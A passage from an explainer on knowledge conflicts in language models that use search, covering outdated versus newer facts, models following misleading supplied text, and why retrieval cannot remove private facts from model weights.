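Most models that search still learn facts in the usual way, then receive extra text from the web or a document store with the user's question. Feldman and colleagues point out that this leaves most of the knowledge in the weights intact. A search can therefore give a model the new president's name without removing the old one, and the model may have to choose between them.

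Outdated and newer facts can also conflict within a model when it doesn't search. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that give an outdated answer by default even though they can produce the newer one. Changing the internal activity at a single layer corrected the answer in 72% to 85% of these cases, so the problem was in how the model selected between the two answers.

Supplying the right text often helps, but how much depends on the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seem to disagree. In a 2021 experiment, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, the contradictory text was fluent, and models followed it 96% of the time. The number of sources also matters. In a third experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages gave the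 memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

A model that readily follows supplied text will also follow it when the text is wrong, as Slocum and colleagues' models did with false search results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

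Outdated facts may be harder than other facts to correct from a database. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least persuasive for facts that change over time or people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted a model's resistance to the text better than how well known the fact was. A search may also return old pages with new ones. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that a model given an old text often repeats the outdated fact even when the correction is in the same prompt.

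An engineer can't easily fix this by suppressing the parts of the network that favour the model's memory over the supplied text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some attention heads favoured memory and others favoured the text, but the heads could switch roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly.

### Which facts a search can fix

A good search is nearly enough to handle an outdated fact. The old answer can stay in the model's weights, and a dated source can supply the new one. The model still has to use the newer source when the question is about the present.

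For a false fact, a search is enough only if the model runs it and finds the correction. Someone who asks whether the extract prevents migraine will probably trigger a useful search. Someone who asks for a weekly plan to manage migraines might not, and the model could then include the extract from memory. Even models trained to look facts up don't always do so at the right time. Feldman and colleagues improved their model's scores by up to 9.3 points by forcing a lookup before each answer.

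Search is least useful for private facts. noyb credits web search with ending ChatGPT's false answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but in that case search could replace a false claim with real information. Lindqvist's number is already correct, so search has no error to fix. It might even find the parents' newsletter and give the number to a model that had never learned it. If a model had learned the number, telling it to withhold the number would still leave it in the weights.

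A limited memory model would suit Lindqvist better, but only if the program that marked the facts had included her number and kept it out of the weights. The administrator would then have to delete every record of the number, including the retired rows that a bitemporal table is designed to keep.
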